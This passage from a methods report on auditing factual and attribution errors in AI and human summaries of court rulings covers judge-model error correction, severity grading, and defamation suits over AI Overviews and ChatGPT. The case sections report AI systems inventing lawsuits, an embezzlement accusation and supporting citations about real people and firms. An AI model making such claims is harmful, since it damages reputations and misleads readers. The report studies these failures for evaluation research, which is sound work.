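The correction looks small only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. Of 1,000 statements, about 108 are wrong. The checker catches 75 of them, misses 32 and flags 45 correct statements, so more than a third of its flags are false alarms. If only 2% of the statements were wrong, it would flag 6.3%, over three times the true rate. If it flagged fewer than 5%, the formula would give a negative error rate, so false alarms alone could explain the flags.

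The estimate also depends on how precisely the researcher knows the two values. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for this. If the checker labels 2,000 statements and the researcher has measured its accuracy on 100 errors and 100 correct statements, the formula gives a 95% interval of about 2.5% to 16.5%. With 300 correct statements instead of 100, the interval shrinks to about 6% to 15%. The extra correct statements help because most statements are correct, so a small mistake in the false alarm rate affects many of them.

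Even that interval is wider than the roughly 8% to 14% from having people rate 400 randomly chosen statements without using the checker. A checker this weak is therefore useful for finding errors but not for estimating how common they are. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, the interval would be about 8.5% to 13%, slightly narrower than with human rating alone. All these intervals assume that statements are independent, and they would be wider if errors clustered within summaries.

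### Measuring the checker on attribution errors

A checker's overall sensitivity can be very different from its sensitivity to attribution errors. Suppose a researcher tests a checker on 60 invented details and 40 attribution errors, and it catches 54 of the invented details and 16 of the attribution errors. Its overall sensitivity is 0.70, but its sensitivity to attribution errors is only 0.40. Suppose it also wrongly flags 5% of correct statements. If the researcher then runs it on summaries whose errors all concern attribution and it flags 12% of the statements, the true error rate is 20%, but using the overall sensitivity would give an estimate of 10.8%.

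To measure specificity, the test should include many correct statements that report allegations, arguments and dissents, because a checker is most likely to flag these by mistake. Specificity measured on statements about filing dates and judges' names would be too high.

As in the pilot for human raters, the researcher will probably have to plant some attribution errors. They can do this by swapping the majority and the dissent, as Demir and Canbaz did,, by deleting "the complaint alleges", or by changing "argued" to "found". The formula allows a test set with an unusually high share of errors, provided that the planted errors are as hard for the checker to detect as real ones. The researcher should check this by calculating sensitivity separately for any real errors the raters found.

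*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against comparing models using one set of accuracy figures for the checker, because the correction can magnify any difference in how the checker treats them. Suppose two summarizers both have a true error rate of 10.8%, but one writes more introductory sentences of the kind that caused false alarms in *CanLegalRAGBench*. If the checker's specificity for that summarizer is 0.92, it will flag about 14.7% of the summarizer's statements. A researcher who corrects this with the shared value of 0.95 will get 14.9% and wrongly conclude that the summarizer is worse. The researcher should measure the checker's accuracy separately on each summarizer's output.

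### Dividing the work

Programs can do exact searches, such as matching quotations to the document. A language model can split the summaries into individual statements, find the relevant passages in the document, and suggest a speaker and legal status for each statement. People should check a sample of the split statements against the original summaries, because if splitting distorts a statement, a model given only the distorted statement can't detect the change.

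People should also review every flag about speaker, status or outcome before anyone counts it as an error. They should then check a random sample of the statements the checker passed. In the worked example, about 3.7% of the passed statements are wrong, so a sample of 300 would contain about 11 missed errors. If the raters find many more than that, the sensitivity figure is probably too high.

Omissions need the most human attention because models detected them poorly in *TriBench-Ko*. A model can still help by suggesting where to look. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) uses a model to flag possible omissions and unsupported claims in summaries of sworn testimony for a person to verify.

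Having the summarizer automatically rewrite its work in response to the checker's complaints would be risky. Kumar and colleagues tested how well a model followed instructions. When the model revised its work using feedback from a checker that had not seen the instructions, the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling it to revise without feedback raised the share to 87%.

The researcher should measure the checker's accuracy again whenever its model or prompt changes, the summarizer changes, or the study moves to a new kind of document. A checker that works well on unanimous court judgments may fail on hearing transcripts. Vendors can update a model without changing its name. Xia and colleagues guarded against this by specifying a dated version of GPT-5.5. If a vendor doesn't offer dated versions, the researcher can keep a fixed set of human-rated statements and run the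 checker on it at the start and end of the study. If the results differ by more than the checker's normal variation between runs, the researcher should measure its accuracy again before correcting error rates.

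## Judging how serious an error is

An error rate gives every error the same weight. A wrong hearing date and an acquittal reported as a conviction each add one to the count, though only the second could make someone lose a job. Researchers therefore also grade errors by severity, and they have used at least three very different scales.

### Three scales

The newspaper surveys asked each source to rate errors from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). American sources gave a mean of 2.8 and Swiss sources 2.5, for factual and subjective errors alike, according to Porlezza and colleagues. The means for some common complaints were:

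| Error | United States | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Address wrong | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Story sensationalized | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Name wrong | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Headline wrong | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Misquoted | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Essential information missing | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Quotes distorted | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Misspelling | 1.9 | 1.7 |

American sources rated misquotations as slightly less serious, on average, than wrong addresses. This is plausible because a wrong address can send people to the wrong place, while many of the misquotations were probably small changes of wording. But an average can hide a few serious errors. Ratings of 1, 1 and 7 have the same average as three ratings of 3, and the 7 might be a quotation that made someone seem to confess to a crime.

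The ratings also depend on who gives them. In a 2009 study of Irish newspapers that Porlezza and colleagues describe, only 3.4% of 134 sources called the errors serious or very serious. Yet when the same researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves, they found errors in more than half. Sources may have overlooked or forgiven errors that didn't affect them.

Errors of context may also do more damage than their ratings suggest. Among American sources, the severity of subjective errors correlated at −0.62 with how credible they found the story, compared with −0.46 for factual errors. (A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship, and 0 would mean no link.) The Swiss figures showed the same pattern. But people who already distrusted a newspaper may have judged its errors more harshly, so these correlations don't prove that misleading stories damaged trust.

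The second scale, which Hagar and colleagues borrowed from Rawte and colleagues for their TikTok study, grades errors as mild, moderate or alarming. An error is mild if its effect is superficial, moderate if it adds fictitious or tangential facts, and alarming if it departs radically from the topic of the prompt. The definition of alarming suits output that drifts off topic and describes an invented person, but it suits legal summaries badly because a serious error in them can stay on topic. For example, "The court said the agency 'knowingly concealed' the audit" presents a rejected accusation as the court's conclusion, but a rater who followed the definitions closely could not call it alarming.

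The EBU and BBC instead asked whether a problem could materially mislead a reader. This test is the best starting point of the three because it concerns what the reader ends up believing, but it doesn't measure how much the false belief matters. An answer that misleads readers about a tariff rate and one that misleads them about whether a named person committed fraud would both count as significant.

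### What libel law asks

American courts have long had to decide which errors matter in an account of an official document. Under the doctrine of *substantial truth*, a statement with some wrong details is not false if its gist is right. *Masson*, the case about altered quotations, applied the doctrine to a speaker's words.

In *Air Wisconsin Airlines Corp. v. Hoeper* (2014), the Supreme Court borrowed libel law's test of material falsehood to apply a law that protects airlines when they report threats. An airline manager had told security officials that an unstable pilot who might be armed had been "terminated today". The airline had not yet fired the pilot, William Hoeper, though he knew it probably would. The Court considered the difference immaterial because a security officer would have reacted the same way to the accurate version.

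The *fair report privilege* protects people who repeat damaging claims made in official proceedings. Section 611 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, requires the report to be "accurate and complete or a fair abridgement". A newspaper can therefore report an allegation made at a trial, even if it is false, as long as it reports the trial fairly. The details vary by state, and some courts have refused to extend the privilege to a complaint that no judge has acted on yet.

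*Time, Inc. v. Firestone* (1976) shows how a report of a judgment can fail this standard. Russell Firestone had accused his wife of extreme cruelty and adultery, and a Florida judge granted him a divorce. *Time* magazine reported that he had won it on both grounds. The judge had mentioned testimony about affairs on both sides but had not found that she committed adultery. He had also awarded her alimony, which Florida law then denied to an adulterous wife. The magazine had, in effect, reported an allegation as a finding. The Supreme Court wrote that even if the judgment was unclear, *Time* was not free to choose the most damaging possible reading. It sent the case back because no court had decided whether the magazine was at fault.

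Neither doctrine can replace a research measure. Both concern damage to someone's reputation, so a summary that turned a conviction into an acquittal would rarely lead to a libel suit, despite the serious error. Courts applying substantial truth also compare a statement with what happened instead of with the document, so an unfaithful summary could pass if its claims were true.

The fair report privilege is closer to what a researcher needs because courts applying it compare an account with an official record. But a court decides only whether the privilege applies, whereas a researcher has to grade hundreds of errors by seriousness. Courts may also consider whether the publisher was careless and whether anyone lost money. Those factors affect who should pay, but not how badly the summary misleads.

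### Wolf River Electric

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. According to one overview, the company was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. Employees noticed the problem around September 2, 2024, according to the complaint that accompanies Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025).

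The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. The complaint describes a 2022 announcement that named ten parties and a 2024 suit against four lenders, and Wolf River was in neither group. The overview cited four web pages, including the 2022 announcement and a local news story about it. According to the complaint, those two pages don't mention Wolf River, and none of the four supports the claim about the lawsuit. The system may have merged pages about the company with pages about the lawsuit.

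Other searches produced different versions, with one placing the suit in 2022 and another in March 2024. A third listed Wolf River among the companies the attorney general had sued, then mentioned court judgments that had returned over $300,000 to consumers. A reader could easily conclude that the company had lost or settled. Some former customers did believe it had settled, according to the complaint as described in PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*.

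The complaint lists three customers who canceled contracts worth about $364,000 in March 2025 after reading about lawsuits. One canceled even though Wolf River's chief executive had assured him the claims were false. These are the company's allegations, and Google could argue that the customers had other reasons to leave.

A Google spokesperson told reporters in 2025 that mistakes can happen with any new technology and that the company had acted quickly to fix the problem. But Wolf River stated in its complaint, filed six months after its employees first saw the text, that the overview was still online. Google had the case moved to federal court, where a judge scheduled a pretrial conference for July 23, 2025, according to Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025). PPC Land mentioned the suit in June 2026 but reported no outcome.

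### Walters v. OpenAI

*Walters v. OpenAI* arose after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint. In May 2023 Fred Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarized the parts of the complaint that Riehl pasted in. He then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open links, but later wrote that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the foundation. Walters had no part in the case, which was not about embezzlement.

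Riehl doubted the answer, found within about an hour and a half that it was false, and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI, which replied that it warned users about errors and that Riehl had not believed the claim. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She held that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. She also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, and noted that Walters had conceded he suffered no actual losses.

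The outcome makes legal sense, but a severity scale based on actual harm would rank this error near the bottom only because its one reader, Riehl, was suspicious. If he had trusted it, the same text could have ruined Walters's reputation. Researchers should therefore grade an error by what it would do to an ordinary reader, especially since they will seldom know what it did to actual readers.

More recent American suits against Google have survived early challenges. In July 2026, Google failed to end a case brought by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In September, an Illinois judge let part of another suit proceed. In that suit, James Keene, an author who says he worked undercover for the FBI, alleges that an AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence, according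 to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Neither decision means Google is liable.

### The Munich ruling

On May 28, 2026, Munich's regional civil court went further and held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews about a publishing house and its subsidiary (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). Its interim injunction temporarily forbids Google to repeat most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

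In January 2026, a search for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an overview that began "Yes". The overview described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and connected it to companies accused of trapping customers in subscriptions. None of the linked pages made that connection. The first source listed, a law firm's article, didn't mention either publisher. The publishers complained on February 2, but a search eight days later gave a similar answer.

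Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, so it should be liable only after someone pointed out an obvious violation. It also cited negative customer reviews of the publisher, and said that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that the overview was Google's own content because Google had evaluated and combined the pages in its own words and added claims that they did not contain. It compared the overview's users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. The court reasoned that users had no reason to check the overview, since it made sense by itself and nothing in it suggested that it might be unreliable. It added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to check every link.

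The ruling also has limits that a short summary could leave out. The publishers supplied a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other companies, and Google offered no detailed evidence against it. The court therefore treated the claim of a connection as untrue for the purposes of an urgent proceeding. This is a weaker finding than one made after a full trial.

PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the publishers also lost on two points. The first was the claim that they worked with a debt collection agency. The court did not think this was damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. The court also refused to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions by dubious means, because the overviews had not said this directly and readers could at most infer it. Researchers should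 be stricter than the court on the second point, since a summary can mislead people through what it implies.

Google announced on June 12 that it would appeal. In Foo (2026), *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, a spokesperson says the case is about "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general. Google also acknowledged that its summaries sometimes miss context or misinterpret web pages. Connor (2026) noted the same day, in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, that the ruling was not yet final.

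In an earlier German case, decided in September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview, according to PPC Land. But it rejected a complaint from surgeons because the overview was not false when read in full. A rater should likewise read the whole summary before grading a sentence in it.

### A grading rule

The scales and court cases suggest three questions that a rater can ask about each error, after deciding what type of error it is.

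1. *Would it change what a reader believes about a person or a ruling?* The rater compares the summary with a corrected version and asks whether a reader would come away with a different idea of what someone did or what the court decided. If not, the error is *minor*.
2. *Is the change harmful?* It might damage someone's reputation, or lead a reader to make a bad decision, such as relying on a law that a court has struck down. If the change is harmless, the error is *moderate*.
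3. *Could the reader notice it?* A harmful error is *serious* if something else in the summary would alert the reader, and *severe* if nothing would.

For the first question, the rater should follow the Munich court, which judged meaning by what an unbiased and reasonable audience would understand. Neither the speaker's intent nor the injured party's interpretation was decisive.

For the third question, the rater should imagine someone who has only the summary. A link to the source document doesn't make an error noticeable, because many people won't open it. A false citation can make an error harder to spot. The overview in Keene's case allegedly cited Wikipedia for the life sentence, but according to his complaint, the Wikipedia article contained no such claim.

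Connor's news article gives the date of the Munich court's ruling as Friday, June 12, but the judgment is dated May 28. This error is minor for a general reader, who would still understand correctly who won and why. It might be more serious for a lawyer counting the days left to appeal, so researchers should decide who the reader is before grading starts.

Suppose a summary of *Youngstown* credits Justice Jackson's framework for presidential power to the Court. This error is moderate because it changes what the reader believes about the ruling but does little harm to most people. The majority did not adopt the framework, though later Supreme Court decisions have relied on it.

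If the whole summary is "The court said the agency 'knowingly concealed' the audit", the error is severe. The reader would believe that the court had condemned the agency, when it had cleared it, and would have no reason to doubt this. If the next sentence reported that the court had entered judgment for the agency, the two sentences would seem to conflict. An attentive reader might then check the judgment, so the error would be serious instead of severe.

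The second question is the hardest to answer consistently. One rater might think a government agency can survive a false accusation, while another might worry about the officials who work there. The written rules should give examples of harm, and the researcher should measure agreement on how serious an error is separately from agreement on whether it exists.

### Weighted scores

To combine the grades into one number, a researcher gives each grade a weight and adds up the results. Suppose two summarizers each summarize the same 100 judgments, with these invented results:

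| Grade | Weight | Summarizer A | Summarizer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 36 | 8 |
| Moderate | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Serious | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Severe | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Total errors | | 40 | 20 |
| Weighted score | | 52 | 84 |

A makes twice as many errors as B, but B's weighted score is about 60% worse because five severe errors account for 50 of its 84 points. Someone who needs to know what courts decided should probably prefer A, even though it gets more dates and job titles wrong.

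But the reversal depends on the weights, which are a value judgment rather than a measurement. With weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, both summarizers would score 46. A researcher who chose the weights after seeing the results could make either summarizer look better, so researchers should set the weights before rating begins.

Weighted scores are also less certain than they look, because a few rare errors can dominate them. If each severe error came from a different summary, 1% of A's summaries and 5% of B's contained one. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 0.2% to 5.4% for A and 2.2% to 11.2% for B. With so few severe errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

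Weighting errors by severity doesn't always change the ranking. In the Swiss newspaper survey, the papers with fewer factual errors also tended to have less serious ones, so a weighted score would probably have ranked them much as the raw count did. A type of error with a high severity rating can also add little to the total if it is rare. In the American survey, wrong addresses had a slightly higher mean rating than misquotations, but they appeared in only 1.7% of stories, compared with 21% for misquotations. Multiplying the percentages by the ratings gives about 6 points per 100 stories for addresses and 63 for misquotations.

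The raw count is still worth publishing because small errors matter too. Among American sources, a story's credibility correlated about as strongly with its total number of errors (−0.58) as with their average severity (−0.54). An editor can also use minor errors to judge how much checking a summary will need. The most useful report gives the number of errors in each grade, along with both totals. A law firm concerned mainly with severe errors can then weight them more heavily, and a newsroom that has to correct every wrong name can use the raw count.

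## Do AI summaries and human reporters make the same errors?

Nobody seems to have compared attribution errors in reporters' stories and AI summaries of the same court rulings. Some researchers have sorted newspapers' printed corrections by type, and others have asked raters to compare human and AI summaries of the same documents. Their results suggest that people and language models make some of the same errors, such as confusing one name with another, but differ on others. The apparent difference depends heavily on how the researchers found the errors.

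### What newspapers correct

*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) classifies 234 corrections that the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei published between January 2020 and December 2023. Most replaced a single word or number.

| What was wrong | Corrections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a person, place or organization | 57 | Washington State for Oregon |
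| Character with the same sound | 23 | A surname, Honda, written with the wrong character |
| Other word | 41 | "Sales" for "operating profit" |
| Number with the right number of digits | 29 | 30 million yen for 35 million |
| Date | 24 | June 2020 for June 2021 |
| Number of digits | 15 | Two tons for 20,000 tons |
| Unit or period | 11 | Per barrel for per gallon |
| Whole phrase | 30 | "Imposed sanctions on Deloitte" for "criticized KPMG" |
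| Grammar | 4 | "11th 1st" for "November 1st" |

The first three rows make up the study's 121 word errors, and the next four make up its 79 number errors.

The researchers then looked for the same types of error in 620 wrong answers by language models. Only one answer had a wrong character with the same sound as the right one, a wrong number of digits or a wrong unit. These errors account for 49 of the newspaper's corrections, or 21%, so the researchers concluded that they are characteristic of human writing.

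The conclusion is most convincing for wrong-character errors. People usually type Japanese by sound and then choose from a list of characters, so they can easily pick the wrong one. A language model doesn't type this way, which probably explains why it rarely makes the same mistake.

The evidence on digits and units is weaker because none of the 620 answers was a summary. In 245 of them, a model answered a general knowledge question. The other 375 came from a collection of deliberately induced errors, which may not resemble the errors a model makes when asked for an accurate answer. A business newspaper also prints far more quantities in tons, barrels and yen than a quiz does, so its reporters have more chances to get a unit wrong. Finding out whether AI summaries contain such errors would require checking summaries of documents full of measurements.

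Human reporters and AI models both got names wrong. Names were the largest group of corrections, and the models often mixed up people in their answers to the general knowledge questions, for example confusing Shinzo Abe with another former Japanese prime minister.

The categories describe which words the newspaper had to replace, so they can't show how often reporters credited a statement to the wrong person. Some of the corrections resemble the errors that matter in legal summaries. In the Deloitte example, the newspaper named the wrong firm and reported criticism as a penalty. In another, it reported that someone had proposed a budget to a legislature, when the proposal was only expected. This error concerns the stage of a proceeding, but the study counts it under "other" word errors, along with quite different mistakes.

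Iwamoto and colleagues also tested whether AI could find human errors. They planted seven types of error in Nikkei articles and asked models to mark the wrong words without consulting any other source. GPT-5.4 did best, with an F1 score of 52%. About 79% of the words it marked were indeed errors, but it found only 39% of the wrong words. On 147 real errors that Nikkei had corrected, its F1 score was 16.9%.

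These low scores are unsurprising, because nothing in an article about a company will show that its capital was 35 million yen instead of 30 million. A checker with access to the court's judgment should do much better. But the drop from 52% to 16.9% is a good reason not to trust a checker tested only on planted errors.

### Corrections and surveys find different errors

In surveys of people named in the news, American sources complained most often about missing information, distorted quotes and misquotations, and seldom about wrong names. The Nikkei corrections, by contrast, suggest that human errors are mostly slips, but the Nikkei list has no category for missing information.

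The way a complaint becomes a correction probably explains much of the gap, though Japanese reporters may also make different errors from American ones. A wrong name is easy to prove, and a newspaper can fix it in one line. If a source says a story left out essential context, the reporter may disagree, and a fair correction might need several paragraphs. According to research that Porlezza and colleagues cite, sources also rarely challenge misquotations, because they are apathetic or anxious, or think complaining isn't worth the trouble.

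The audit of browser summaries by Xia and colleagues can't be compared directly with the Nikkei corrections, because the errors were found in different ways. Xia and colleagues compared AI sentences with the original articles, and attribution errors were the largest group. The Nikkei list contains only errors that the newspaper had already found and decided to correct. The two results therefore don't show that people confuse names while models confuse speakers. A similar check of Nikkei's stories against interview recordings might reveal many uncorrected wrong attributions. Lawyers were also misquoting courts in briefs before ChatGPT existed.

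The same bias can make AI look worse. Judges and reporters tend to notice nonexistent cases in court filings, so a list of publicly reported AI errors would contain many invented cases but few missing attributions.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared human and AI summaries directly in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looking for conclusions broader than the original research supported. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high for AI summaries as for human ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The ten models tested included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which newer models have replaced.

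In a legal summary, the equivalent error would be to report that a court banned a practice when it banned it only in prisons. Of the six questions for classifying errors, the summary would fail the one about limits. Models may well drop limits more often than legal reporters do, but the study covered only scientific texts. Scientists often state the limits of their findings in a standard place, while judges may scatter the limits of a ruling through a long opinion.

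### Blind comparisons

In early 2024, Australia's financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), tested whether AI could summarize submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Amazon Web Services ran the trial with Meta's Llama2-70B model. Ten ASIC employees and the model summarized the same five submissions with similar instructions, according to a news report quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. The instructions asked for mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, with page numbers and context.

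Five other employees scored the summaries without knowing that AI had written some of them. The human summaries got 61 of 75 points and the AI summaries 35, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024). The assessors found that the AI summaries included incorrect information, missed key points and "made strange choices about what to highlight". ASIC's chair told a Senate committee that one AI summary was bland but not misleading, whereas Amazon's draft report described some of the summaries as misleading.

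The trial is now mainly of historical interest. The model is long obsolete, the testers had only a week to improve it and its instructions, and five submissions are a tiny sample. The scores also combined accuracy with qualities such as length and coherence, so they don't show how many errors the people or the model made. The design was sensible, though, because both had the same documents and much the same task.

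In *CaseSumm*, Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues (2025) came closer to comparing errors in legal summaries. They gave law students U.S. Supreme Court opinions with five summaries of each: the official syllabus, summaries from the legal publishers Westlaw and Oyez, and two AI summaries, one from GPT-4 Turbo and one from a small Mistral model trained on syllabuses. The students didn't know where each summary came from. They ranked the summaries for coverage, relevance, clarity and style, and counted the false facts in each.

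GPT-4 Turbo's summaries often ranked above the human ones, including the syllabus, but not for factual correctness. The researchers found errors in the AI summaries, including wrong citations of precedents and misrepresentations of the facts and procedural history. A trained reader can therefore rate a summary highly even though it misreports what happened in the lower courts.

The students in the study covered only 33 different cases, which is too few to compare rare types of error. The researchers had also removed concurrences and dissents from the collection, since the syllabus is meant to summarize the majority opinion. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it means the study can't show whether a summarizer attributes a dissenting judge's views to the Court.

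*Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) also reports that five versions of small language models scored well below human summaries, especially on legal accuracy, when a legal expert assessed them on 25 Icelandic court rulings. Models of that size are a poor guide to what the best current ones can do, particularly in a language with few speakers.

### The largest recent test

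Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) used much stronger models in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Between March and May 2026, they ran these models on five collections of documents: Chinese novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded scientific talks, and European Union legal acts with official summaries in 24 languages.

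For each document, raters saw the human summary and all five AI summaries in random order, without being told that any of them was human. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six. Three people rated each of 1,820 sets of summaries, including 720 for the EU acts.

Raters preferred the human summary to the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. On average, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than every model's on informativeness and faithfulness. Summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human ones on coherence.

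Earlier studies often favored the models. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people preferred AI summaries so clearly that the researchers considered conventional summarization research unnecessary. In 2024, other researchers found AI news summaries about as good as ones they had commissioned from freelance writers. Liu and colleagues argue that when raters give only an overall preference, smooth writing can make up for missing content.

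This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Their own raters also ranked the summaries overall and preferred the human ones, even though the models were much better than those of 2023. Scoring faithfulness first may have made the raters pay more attention to it. The human summaries may also have been better than those in the earlier studies, some of which may have used hastily written summaries.

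The researchers worried that the models had seen the published human summaries during training, so they had 81 people write 120 new ones without AI. With the new summaries, the human lead over the models on faithfulness and informativeness grew. For the EU acts, the lead on faithfulness rose from 0.38 to 0.44 points. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one set of human summaries. It doesn't fully rule out an effect from training data, because the new summaries covered the same documents, and a model that had memorized an official summary could still have benefited from it.

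The result favors human writers of legal summaries, but it is weak evidence about misattribution because an EU legal act has few speakers to confuse and a single faithfulness score can't distinguish a wrong speaker from a wrong date. The raters were native-level speakers of each language who had passed a test, but they weren't necessarily lawyers. The study also didn't test GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models as of December 2026, so the human lead may since have shrunk or disappeared.

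### Background that writers add on purpose

Liu and colleagues also object to checking summaries against the source document alone. Under that rule, any statement in the summary that isn't in the document counts as an error, even if it is true. They argue that people more often add outside material deliberately, to help the reader, while models more often make it up. The rule would then count people's helpful additions as errors.

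Their results support part of this argument. They used four automated tools to check claims against outside sources, and human summaries scored higher on average with all four. When they checked against the source document alone, human summaries fell below the models' average in only one collection, the scientific papers. The human texts there were news articles for general readers, and the instructions invited the models to explain technical terms. In the other four collections, including the EU acts, the instructions prohibited outside information.

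Models also add accurate background. In the browser audit by Xia and colleagues, accurate background was more common than made-up claims. It is therefore better to judge an addition by whether it is true than by who wrote it.

A news report about a judgment is more like the science articles than the EU summaries. Suppose a reporter covering the invented audit case adds that the agency's director resigned last month. The judgment doesn't mention this, but readers may want to know it. It would be fair to mark the statement as unsupported if it came from a summarizer told to use only the judgment, but not if it came from the reporter. A comparison should therefore group such statements separately, but still count them as errors if they are false or wrongly attributed to the court.

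### How CNN and Fox News misreported a ruling

On June 28, 2012, CNN and Fox News told viewers that the U.S. Supreme Court had struck down the individual mandate, the part of President Obama's health care law that required people to have insurance. The Court had upheld it. *We’re getting wildly differing assessments* reconstructs the mistake from interviews with the people involved. Tom Goldstein, then the publisher of SCOTUSblog, wrote it for the site, which covers the Court and reported the ruling correctly that morning.

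The government had argued that Congress could impose the mandate under its power to regulate commerce or, failing that, its power to tax. When the Court released paper copies of the decision at about 10:06 a.m., both networks' producers began reading the syllabus. Chief Justice John Roberts's conclusion that the commerce power did not support the mandate appeared near the bottom of page 2 (U.S. Supreme Court, 2012). The conclusion that the mandate was valid as a tax appeared on page 3.

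The CNN producer told colleagues that it "looks like" the Court had struck down the mandate, and said yes when they asked whether they could report this. The Fox producer said he was "100%" sure. Moments later the CNN producer reached page 3 and said "Wait, wait," but the network's web and social media teams were already publishing the news. CNN corrected its email alert nine minutes after sending it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fox, CNN blow it in initial calls on Supreme Court healthcare ruling* (2012). Fox never published a formal correction and said in a statement that it had "reported the facts, as they came in".

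Of the six questions, this error fails the one about outcome. The networks were right that the commerce argument had failed, but they mistook the defeat of one argument for the result of the case. A legal research tool could make the same error by reporting a rejected argument as the court's ruling.

CNN also dropped its reporter's caveats. She said on air that this was a first reading and that the justices appeared to have struck down the mandate, but the on-screen banner presented this as fact. The Huffington Post then repeated CNN's news on Twitter without crediting CNN, which is a human example of attribution drift.

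Deadline pressure certainly contributed, but it can't be the whole cause, because Bloomberg reported the ruling correctly at 10:07:32, seven seconds before Fox's false banner and 12 seconds before CNN's. Bloomberg's reporters had read on to the next page. Expertise didn't prevent the error either. A prominent lawyer who had worked on the case read the same passage for CBS and said that the mandate was invalid, but he kept reading and corrected himself 12 seconds later.

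In the newspaper surveys, sources most often blamed errors on reporters who didn't understand the subject. They cited this in 26% of the American stories with errors, compared with 19% for deadline pressure and 7% for pressure to beat competitors, according to Porlezza and colleagues. These are guesses by people outside the newsroom. On the morning of the health care ruling, the producers seem to have understood the sentence they read but hadn't read enough of the ruling.

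A language model might make the same mistake if it received only part of the ruling. Some tools cut off long files or select a few passages for the model to read, and a tool that selected page 2 but not page 3 would give the model the same incomplete picture that the producers had. Models can also make errors when the text is missing altogether. In an informal test described in *Can AI Write Case Summaries Like ICLE?*, Navarro (2026) asked free versions of four AI tools to summarize ten cases for a legal education institute in Michigan. Claude sometimes said it couldn't open an opinion, but it also reversed some holdings and guessed what a case was about from its title.

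When a model receives the whole ruling, missing text can't explain the error. The model might give too much weight to the argument that takes up the most pages. It might also rely on commentary in its training data, which in the health care case had focused on the commerce power. Both explanations are conjecture, but a researcher could test them by giving a model the first two pages of a syllabus, then the full syllabus, then the whole opinion. If the error disappeared once the model had page 3, missing text would be the likely cause. If it remained, the researcher could try a ruling that nobody had written about yet, to see whether commentary in the training data was responsible. A parallel test could give some reporters five minutes with a ruling and others an hour.

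### Designing a matched comparison

The missing study would compare news reports and AI summaries of the same rulings, judging both by the same rules. The main difficulty is making the comparison fair without changing what reporters normally do.

*The rulings.* Reporters probably wrote their stories about old rulings without AI, but a model's summary may draw on those stories if they were in its training data. Stories about new rulings appeared too late to be in the training data, but reporters may have used AI to write them. The researcher could choose new rulings, ask each newsroom how it produced its story, and have a second group of reporters write about some of the same rulings under supervision, without AI. Newspapers cover only rulings they consider newsworthy, so the supervised reporters could also write about ordinary ones.

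The sample should include many rulings with dissents and many that recite disputed allegations. If 10% of news reports and 20% of AI summaries contained a misattribution, a study would need about 200 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing reports and summaries of the same rulings may reduce that number.

The model should receive the complete ruling and write a news report for the same audience as the reporters. In Navarro's test, a tool that couldn't open the opinion was doing a different task from the people who wrote the institute's summaries. The researcher should also use the ruling itself, not the human version, as the answer key. Navarro judged the tools partly by whether they chose the same main points as the institute, so they could lose marks for a defensible difference in emphasis.

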